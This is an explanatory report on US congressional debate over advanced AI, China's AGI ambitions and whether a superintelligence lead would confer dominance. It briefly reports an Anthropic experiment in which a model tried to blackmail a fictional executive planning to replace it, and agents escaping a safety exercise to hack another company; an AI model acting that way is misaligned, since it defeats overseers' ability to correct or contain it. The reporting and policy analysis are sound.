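In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The discussion was broader than the title, which presupposes that the US must lead. The transcript (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025) lists 16 members and three witnesses: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank; and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had worked on AI at the Pentagon.

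The chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, opened by calling AI the space race of the 21st century and saying that whoever leads in it may determine the balance of power. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, then played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He described the army as a form of AGI that had escaped human control. He said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us".

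Krishnamoorthi was combining two opposite dangers. An AI that spies on Americans for Beijing does what its owners want, while the machines in *The Matrix* obey nobody and would threaten the Chinese as much as anyone else. An American lead might protect the country from the first danger but not, on its own, from the second. His proposal made more sense than his description of the problem, because he wanted neither country to release AI until people knew it was safe.

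Beall did separate the two, saying the United States was in one race with China for commercial, military and political advantage, and in another that pitted "humanity against time", because people might lose control of superintelligence. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test models for this danger. He also wanted a narrow dialogue with China about uncontrollable AI if it seemed close.

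Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, understood the danger of losing control of AI but treated it as part of the rivalry with China. He said AI would soon do its own research and in effect write its own rules, sometimes in ways people couldn't control. He asked how America could use this while keeping China from doing the same, and what red line China must not cross. Beall answered that the red line was AI that builds its own successors, which would be dangerous in any country. Moran agreed, and repeated that America had to win the race.

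Building such a system first is no protection if nobody can control it. Moran's position makes sense if American companies would be more careful, and Clark told the committee that they could manage the risk at home but that "we can't manage this in China". But Clark had just described an experiment in which his own company's model tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it.

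Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, avoided the confusion. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she asked for written answers.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether safety would slow America down. Clark didn't think so, and said seat belts and airbags had made more people want to buy cars. Mahnken said too much emphasis on safety "absolutely" could. Johnson said he wanted to believe Clark but thought safety and speed would compete for scarce resources.

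Members of Congress also raised jobs and energy. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked who would retrain workers in places that had already lost their factories. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was worried about unemployment among young graduates. Torres followed his prediction about superintelligence by defending tax credits for clean energy, since China was adding electricity capacity about eight times as fast as the United States.

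Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, wrote that members had shown an awareness of AGI that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". Their questions show that politicians from both parties could seriously discuss losing control of AI. But these members sat on a committee that exists to study China, and they were responding to witnesses who had just told them about the risk, so the hearing is weak evidence of what the rest of Congress thought.

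### A bill to ban superintelligence

In November 2025 Sanders posted a video asking who controls AI and for what purpose, which assumes that someone controls it. By September 2026 he was arguing that the companies were losing control. Over a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped from a safety exercise and hacked another company, and staff at AI companies were issuing their own warnings. On September 3 he and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban.

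Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. The first, which many people would call AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

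The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to show the department their plans before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors would also ban AI with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction.

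In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that another of these traits is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said today's models can do this, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. That might not bother Sanders, who wants those companies to stop, but it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and his hope that the technology would bring medical breakthroughs.

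The ban also wouldn't bind China. Sanders and Casar want the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people object to America pausing before there is such an agreement, and answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments. That supports regulating AI, but it doesn't explain what America should do if China carries on.

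The strength of the objection depends on whether anyone could control superintelligence. If nobody could, China would endanger itself by building it, and both governments would have a reason to agree to a ban. If China could, an American pause might give it the lead that Mace fears. On September 23, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill and the day before Xi visited the White House, Khanna called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these dangers, preferred "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors.

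In November Casar proposed a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He wrote "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. He later said that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the next Congress and might even attract Republicans. Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) reports that he had already been looking for common ground with civil libertarians on the right, though on surveillance and data privacy.

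Such a ban would target the process that the companies think could turn a small lead into a large one. But legislators would have to decide how much help from AI to allow, and AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. When an interviewer asked Casar how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft law in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence. The government would gain the power to block models, which Amodei had called for in June, but only if it convinced a court that a model posed an imminent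 catastrophic risk. That would be hard to prove for a danger nobody has seen before. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### After the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says anger over data centres contributed to their victories. Most Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, lost their races, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

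The result has helped members worried about consumers more than those worried about superintelligence. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, named electricity costs as one of his priorities. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, plans bills to require independent testing of leading models and make companies liable for harm their AI causes. These plans wouldn't ban anything, though independent testing could help detect a model that its makers can't control. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the plans.

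President Trump can veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to favour light regulation. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is more likely than people expect, because a crisis could win over Republicans, or Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. Democratic committee chairs will also be able to hold hearings, which Trump can't veto, and compel company leaders to testify. Casar wants them to testify under oath.

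Sanders has since declared AI a national emergency and called again for a pause and a ban. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes him saying that people in the Senate are "beginning to wake up". He has an interest in saying so, and his colleagues haven't yet voted on his bill. So far, Congress has passed no law restricting the development of advanced AI.

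| Measure | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Prohibit publishing intimate images without consent | Law since 2025 |
| Ten-year block on state AI rules | Prevent most state and local regulation | Senate rejected it, 99–1, in 2025 |
| Remote access bill | Restrict China's use of advanced chips abroad | Passed the House in January 2026; the Senate had not passed it by May |
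| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Make developers submit advanced models for testing | Introduced in September 2025; not law |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Control exports of advanced technology | Introduced in April 2026; not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Introduced in September 2026; not law |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | Ban recursive self-improvement | Proposed for the next Congress |

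Bills that haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

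## Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

Raja Krishnamoorthi told Congress in June 2025 that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. Many specialists on Chinese policy disagree, because officials mostly talk about putting AI into factories and hospitals. Others think Beijing also wants AGI and expects the use of AI in factories and hospitals to help it get there. The evidence fits something in between. The state pays for some AGI research as a long-term bet, while several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI mainly with private money.

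### One term, two meanings

Much of the dispute is about what the Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) means. *Tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the whole phrase can mean AGI, or just AI that handles many kinds of task, as ChatGPT already did in 2022.

China's top leaders first used the term AGI in April 2023, when the Politburo called for developing it and building an "innovation ecosystem" around it. In 2025 ChinaTalk set out the arguments as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Sceptic. ChatGPT had come out five months before the Politburo met, and the Believer says everyone was talking about human-level AI, so the leaders must have discussed it too. The Sceptic replies that Party media usually explain a big announcement afterwards. A couple of months after the meeting, an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper,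 referred to it and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI. The article said general-purpose AI was still in its "early stages" and did not present it as a machine that could outthink people.

The term appeared again in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. Planners encouraged work on several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and on exploring "pathways" towards 通用人工智能. In the next sentence they called for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models to advance side by side. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that the modest reading no longer works, because the planners distinguish 通用人工智能 from general-purpose models. Johanna Costigan, writing in the DigiChina collection on the plan, still translates the term as "general-purpose AI". She thinks it describes how widely people can use a tool, whereas American definitions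 of AGI stress likeness to human intelligence.

Qian is probably right about what the sentence means. Chinese companies had been selling general-purpose models for about three years, so nobody needed to explore pathways to them. But Costigan makes a good case that the sentence matters little. The government's 2026 work report, which sets its tasks for that year, doesn't mention AGI. Officials seem to see AGI as a subject for long-term research.

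### What the state pays for

Because the words are ambiguous, ChinaTalk's Sceptic looks at budgets. After the 2017 AI plan, the government announced an "AI megaproject" that came to about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry made AGI a priority in a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the Metaverse. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, about 1% the size of the 100,000-chip clusters American companies were building.

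In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised AI companies a much larger sum, 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years. That is $28 billion a year, while the backers of Stargate, an American data-centre project, said they intended to spend $100 billion a year. The bank's money is also for chips, robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. The Sceptic doubts that cautious state bankers would risk much of it on AGI.

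China's chips are scattered too. By one estimate the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but their owners put them in many smaller data centres and left a lot of them underused. The Sceptic concludes that China lacks belief in AGI more than it lacks chips. That goes too far, because local governments and state companies bought many of those chips for their own purposes, and even a central government that believed in AGI might need years to bring them together.

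Officials also kept steering AI companies towards applications. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025 to discuss the government's plans for the year. The resulting report promised more use of large models, AI-enabled phones and the AI+ initiative, but no AGI programme. Xi Jinping sometimes invokes "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era project that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite, but ChinaTalk found no sign that he had started a similar project for AGI, and judged that the Sceptic had won.

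### The case that AGI is already policy

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) argues that the Party pursues frontier research and the adoption of AI as one strategy. In this view, adoption brings in revenue and public support, while breakthroughs free China from foreign technology and may lead to AGI. The paper rejects the sceptics' assumption that a government focused on applications isn't serious about AGI.

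Its best evidence comes from city and provincial governments. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, known as BIGAI. They put Zhu Song-chun, a computer vision expert who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, in charge of building "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city published a plan to pool computing power, fund research on large models and look for new routes to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems.

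Anhui province followed with a three-year plan for general AI. More than 300 teams entered a related competition, whose winners could get provincial subsidies if they moved to Anhui. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme that divided AGI into five fields, including embodied, scientific and brain-inspired intelligence. CSET describes a similar effort in Wuhan, where in 2021 Huawei, a local development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". Even there, the immediate aim was to spread AI through the city's industry, science and commerce.

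BIGAI is hard for a strict sceptic to explain. Officials founded it more than two years before ChatGPT made AGI fashionable, and its mission to reproduce core human abilities goes well beyond general-purpose software. So the Chinese state has deliberately funded AGI research, but this doesn't establish the Jamestown Foundation's further claim that AGI is a "top-priority project".

That larger claim relies on the ambiguity of the Chinese terms. When the industry ministry discussed "general large models" in June 2025, the foundation concluded that AGI was now part of "the operating system of national industrial strategy". But nine months later, planners listed those same general-purpose models separately from AGI. None of the passages the foundation quotes from the AI+ policy uses the term for AGI, and Xi didn't use it in the 2018 remarks that the foundation says presupposed AGI ambitions.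 If the theory is supported whether or not officials mention AGI, nothing they say could count against it. The foundation also treats a speech by Alibaba's chief executive as a sign of what the Party thinks.

Still, pursuing applications doesn't rule out pursuing AGI. The Five-Year Plan calls for improving models through repeated use in valuable applications. Examples of AI in hospitals and robot factories therefore can't show that Beijing has no interest in AGI.

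### AGI through robots

Qian takes a middle position, describing Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". On this account, scientists and companies are driving China's interest in AGI from below, and their ideas are gradually reaching the top. Many of them also expect to get there differently from the Americans. The leading American companies think AI will improve itself mainly by writing code and doing AI research. Qian finds that many Chinese researchers expect a slower cycle that runs through the physical world:

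1. Engineers build a model that takes in images and sound as well as text. They add a "world model", which predicts how the surroundings will respond to an action.
2. They put the model in a robot, so it can act on its surroundings. The physical world is more complicated than any simulation, so the robot produces data that engineers can't get from text.
3. They use the results to train the model again. Suppose a robot pushes a cup, predicts that it will slide and sees it tip over. The error improves the model, which goes back into the robot for another attempt.

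Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, has described the whole cycle. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered research on robots of this kind in China in the 1980s, expects AI to learn first from people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally from the physical world. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), argues that a model can't keep improving on existing data alone, because what people have expressed is limited. Parts of this cycle already exist. Local governments have paid for "boot camps" where hundreds of robots practise tasks, and Ant Group has released a "universal brain" for robots as a step towards AGI.

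This theory suits China's circumstances, as Qian acknowledges. A shortage of chips could be decisive if AGI depends on automated coding, but if it depends on robots, China's factories become an advantage and its chipmakers have more time to catch up. The theory also suits scientists who need official support, because the government wants robots to make up for a shrinking workforce and they can present AGI work as a contribution to AI+.

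Qian cites the Five-Year Plan as evidence that the researchers have influence, because its language on agents, swarms and robots resembles what leading scientists had already been saying about AGI. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive the physical and social world, act in it and adapt to it. The shared vocabulary shows that planners listen to these scientists, but not that they accept the scientists' goal, since an official who wants robots to look after old people could use the same language.

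### What the companies want

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek fits Qian's account less well. In May 2026, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that he was telling investors AGI research would come before commercialisation. He spent about four hours answering investors' questions that month, and an alleged transcript leaked in July. The Low Down, a newsletter that published translated excerpts, warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording the transcript came from. Bloomberg hasn't verified the transcript either, but its report in Fortune (2026) says he suspended a new funding round partly because he was frustrated by reports of his remarks, which suggests that at least some of the remarks are genuine.

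In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek's models should first be useful to DeepSeek itself. He thinks the quickest route to AGI is for the models to help its researchers build the next version faster. AI can't yet do this work alone, but he is "quite certain" that his company needs AI's help to build AGI. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, though he thinks progress could accelerate as AI does more of the research. The main obstacle is "continual learning", a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after it has been trained. Liang admits that nobody has found a method that works.

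This is close to what Dario Amodei and Sam Altman expect. Liang does think his company will eventually make robots, but he reverses the order that Qian describes. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he considers world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence and thinks self-improving AI will then solve the problems of robotics.

Wu has been even more ambitious in public. In February 2025 he called AGI Alibaba's "ultimate goal". Wages account for half of the world's GDP, he said, so AI with more than 80% of human capabilities would create the world's largest industry. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. But at a conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used the vast majority of the company's computing power, while American companies put huge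 amounts into next-generation research. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates his remarks and those of three other leading researchers.

Tang Jie founded Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai and has many government customers. He has said that Zhipu does research on superintelligence and aims to lead the world. At the January conference he suggested that machines might exceed people in some areas by combining vast memory, programming and fast search, and he wanted to teach them to criticise and correct themselves. He also said that Chinese companies were congratulating themselves on their open models, but that the best American models were closed and the real gap between the two countries might be widening.

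Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. At the conference he quoted his own chatbot as telling him that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation.

Yan Junjie of MiniMax has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communists' retreat across China in 1934–35, but many of his peers regard MiniMax as a purely commercial company. In February 2026 MiniMax announced that AI was generating 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute had earlier claimed that one of its systems discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Neither organization mentioned recursive self-improvement, though Qian thinks most technical readers would say both were attempting it. Qian doesn't suspect them of hiding anything, since automating research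 is useful to a company whether or not it believes in AGI.

Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and now works at Tencent, was the most cautious of the four speakers in January. He said Chinese researchers quickly master a method once someone has proved it works, but too few will take on problems like continual learning, where nobody knows whether success is possible. He also worried about the supply of chipmaking machines and China's weak market for business software.

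Some of this is advertising. Zhang Peng described the robot cycle shortly before Zhipu went public, and "AGI" is a popular business slogan in China. Chinese laboratories may also mean something less ambitious by the term than American readers assume. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that they generally define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Liang's commitment is easier to believe because he put 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's first outside funding round.

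### Whose money is it?

According to the leaked transcript, Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". That isn't literally true. A Chinese report translated by Sinocism (2026) lists the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund as contributing 1 billion yuan to the funding round, compared with 10 billion from Tencent. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan, so the fund supplied at most 2% of the money. At the reported valuation, its stake would be about 0.25% of the company.

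The Party can put pressure on any Chinese company whatever its stake, so a small shareholding doesn't mean it has little influence. Graylin reports that investors expect the state to support DeepSeek as a national champion. He also found central and local governments seeking shares in start-ups, which often resist because state owners could make it harder to sell abroad. Liang talks of a "historic mission" to end China's dependence on foreign chips. The Party wants that too, so officials have a good reason to help him whether or not they share his interest in AGI.

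### What Kimi K3 changed

In mid-July 2026, as Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the start-up Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3. A week earlier the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot has about 300 employees and that early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind its Fable 5. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in independent tests, and Moonshot charged a third of Fable 5's price. Fortune (2026) reports that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

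Some reactions to Kimi K3 were excessive. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), although its own report said that Moonshot might have relied on distillation and smuggled chips and that stronger American models were on the way. Mowshowitz called the headline wrong in *On Kimi K3*. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, said in December 2025 that he thanked God China didn't seem very "AGI-pilled". He was working for OpenAI by the time K3 came out, and Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that he didn't think distillation alone could explain such a good model.

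The Wire China called K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 a "shock" to people who thought Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier. It blamed analysts for concluding from Beijing's interest in applications that China as a whole was ignoring AGI. The criticism is fair when applied to companies. A laboratory that only wanted to adapt last year's technology wouldn't have trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

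But K3 is weak evidence of what the government wants. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and the investment firm HSG, according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot's decision to let anyone download the model also has a commercial explanation. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that a company without enough chips to serve every user can still gain influence if others run its model.

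State media didn't present K3 as a step towards AGI either. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) praised it for narrowing the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. Zhang's *从追赶到“摸高”，中国大模型的AGI征途* (2026), in the newspaper *Beijing News*, had "AGI journey" in its headline but was mostly about chip design, finance, industry and overseas customers. On the day Xi spoke, China's economic planning agency issued an action plan for AI cooperation. Its eight headings included data, computing power, skills and safety, but not AGI.

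### What has aged badly, and what to watch for

Chinese officials may not always mean general-purpose AI by 通用人工智能, and DeepSeek no longer looks like the only Chinese laboratory that wants AGI, contrary to confident claims from 2025. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that other companies now discuss recursive self-improvement on calls with investors, though he considers himself an outlier in thinking Chinese companies take it so seriously. Thompson also notes a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which would direct its own improvement without human help.

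The sceptics' argument about money now looks especially weak. In 2025 ChinaTalk called the funding gap between Chinese and American laboratories "a rout" and cited an estimate that DeepSeek was worth between $1 billion and $10 billion. A year later investors valued it at about $54 billion, not counting the money they were putting in. That is still small by American standards, but it shows that Chinese investors are willing to back a company whose founder puts AGI first.

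The sceptics' account of the central government has held up better. ChinaTalk said in 2025 that radical centralisation of resources, along with a change of tone in public statements, could signal a shift towards AGI. The tone has since changed slightly, in one sentence of a Five-Year Plan. But there is still no known national project to build AGI, and local officials are still working towards other targets. The Chongqing Municipal Government's AI plan for 2026 to 2030, published on July 31, for example, sets targets of more than 250 billion yuan for the value of core AI industries and over 90% adoption of AI agents and devices.

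A state-led drive to build AGI would probably change what officials say. The Politburo or State Council might set a date for reaching AGI, and *People's Daily* might explain that by the term the leaders meant AI as capable as people, the opposite of what it did in 2023. State funds might also put tens of billions of dollars into one or two laboratories and tell them to put research ahead of customers. If Alibaba started spending most of its computing power on research at the government's request, that would be much stronger evidence of such a drive than another speech about superintelligence.

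Secrecy would be harder to interpret. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes what Beijing might do with a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Beijing could let the company release the model, give ministries and trusted companies access first, or keep it entirely within laboratories and ministries. A government might choose secrecy because it feared cyberattacks, without any plan to build AGI.

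The most reliable sign of an AGI project would be officials taking chips from scattered data centres and competing companies and giving them to a few teams training general models. The Five-Year Plan's proposal to study extremely large computing clusters could be a first step, but such clusters could also serve ordinary customers, so it would matter who got to use them. Beijing could keep quiet about the project, but it would have trouble hiding the buildings and power supply for 100,000 chips, or the complaints of companies that had lost theirs.

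## Would the first to build superintelligence dominate the rest?

Dario Amodei and others at the American AI companies argue that the first to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. Their argument needs four premises to be true, and any one of them could be false even if the others hold. Much of the best evidence dates from autumn 2026, when outsiders first got a detailed look at how fast the companies' unreleased models were improving.

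### Premise 1: AI will soon do most AI research

AI can clearly write code, but it is less clear whether it can decide what is worth trying, an ability researchers call "taste". *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of taste, designing experiments and learning from the results.

The test has eight open-ended problems like those that researchers at leading companies work on. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to do next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so none can score higher just by programming better. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, with at least two on each, and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

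Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it could reach their score with less than half the experimental computing, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. The 2.3 figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

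The same study also measured the final scores that models reach. By that measure, they have improved no faster than before, doubling every 14.6 months. Models now find good answers much more quickly, but the quality of those answers hasn't risen as sharply. Sherburn also gave the models their problems, while human researchers have to choose their own, and choosing problems may be the most valuable part of research taste.

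People still direct most of the work at the companies. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI research. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind in October 2026 still needed a human to steer or contribute. The two companies measure different things, but by either measure AI is not close to doing most of the research by itself. That could change quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The premise isn't true yet, but it is the best supported of the four.

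### Premise 2: Progress will accelerate and the lead will grow

The most direct evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. METR's staff based the estimate on 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees.

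The estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the case.

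The speed-up may have another explanation. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of online comments, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, so it may have got the same benefit late. If so, the speed-up happens once and doesn't feed on itself. METR accepts that other factors probably mattered in late 2025 but thinks AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, though its reasons are redacted.

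In November OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the "pretraining loss" of 13 models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

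This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, yet the models became far more useful. Most of the gains came from later training, which loss doesn't capture. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about later training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

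AI may not have caused the fall in loss, either. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI solved the problem in about March 2026 and could then apply two years of ordinary human research at once, on much larger computers than before. That would produce a sudden drop in loss without self-improvement. If gw is right, loss can't keep falling at the same rate for long, so the models OpenAI trains in 2027 should test this explanation.

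Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own work, although AI was writing most of its production code. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. The following month, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. DeepMind's work may have sped up in the weeks between, but an executive's explanation of his company's success in an interview is weaker evidence than the company's own measurements.

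If METR is right about Anthropic, the acceleration could go much further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working to double the pace of progress overall:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing. If computing grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to become more productive by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
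3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so the figure today may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra thinks that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But researchers who work ten times as fast still have to wait for experiments to run, which could stop the compounding (step 2). METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too.

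The premise requires both faster progress and a growing lead. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and Google hasn't, Google should be falling behind, yet it produced an above-trend model by spending more. A rich competitor can apparently make up for slower self-improvement for some time. China's companies would find this harder because they have less money and far fewer chips.

### Premise 3: Better AI will bring superior power

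Claude Mythos is the best evidence that a new model can have strategic effects, because an attacker could use its hacking abilities straight away, without a new factory, missile or army. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a country that could detect all its enemy's cyber intrusions while disabling the enemy's communications might have a great advantage in a conventional war, at least at first. He doesn't know whether this is realistic.

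But Mythos also shows how such an advantage can disappear. Anthropic gave it to defenders first, and once they fix a flaw, nobody can use that flaw against an updated system. An attacker who waits to exploit a flaw may find it already fixed, but using it right away would reveal it to defenders. Fearon adds that when both sides have strong cyber capabilities, neither can be sure that its own systems will work, which should make each more reluctant to start a war.

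Physical weapons take longer. If AI designed an excellent drone swarm, a country would still need factories to build it and armed forces that knew how to use it. Fearon expects that work to involve thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and don't share all they know. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not be able to.

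Military superiority doesn't guarantee political control either. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that there would be limits to what a powerful state could achieve even with "wonder-weapons", such as AI that reveals everything on a battlefield. In the Gulf War of 1991, Leopold Aschenbrenner's main analogy, Iraq lost quickly, but Saddam Hussein ruled for another 12 years. It took a second war to remove him, and American troops then fought an insurgency for years.

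#### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A country that wanted to dominate China or the United States would also have to deal with the other country's nuclear weapons. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually won. He likens a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

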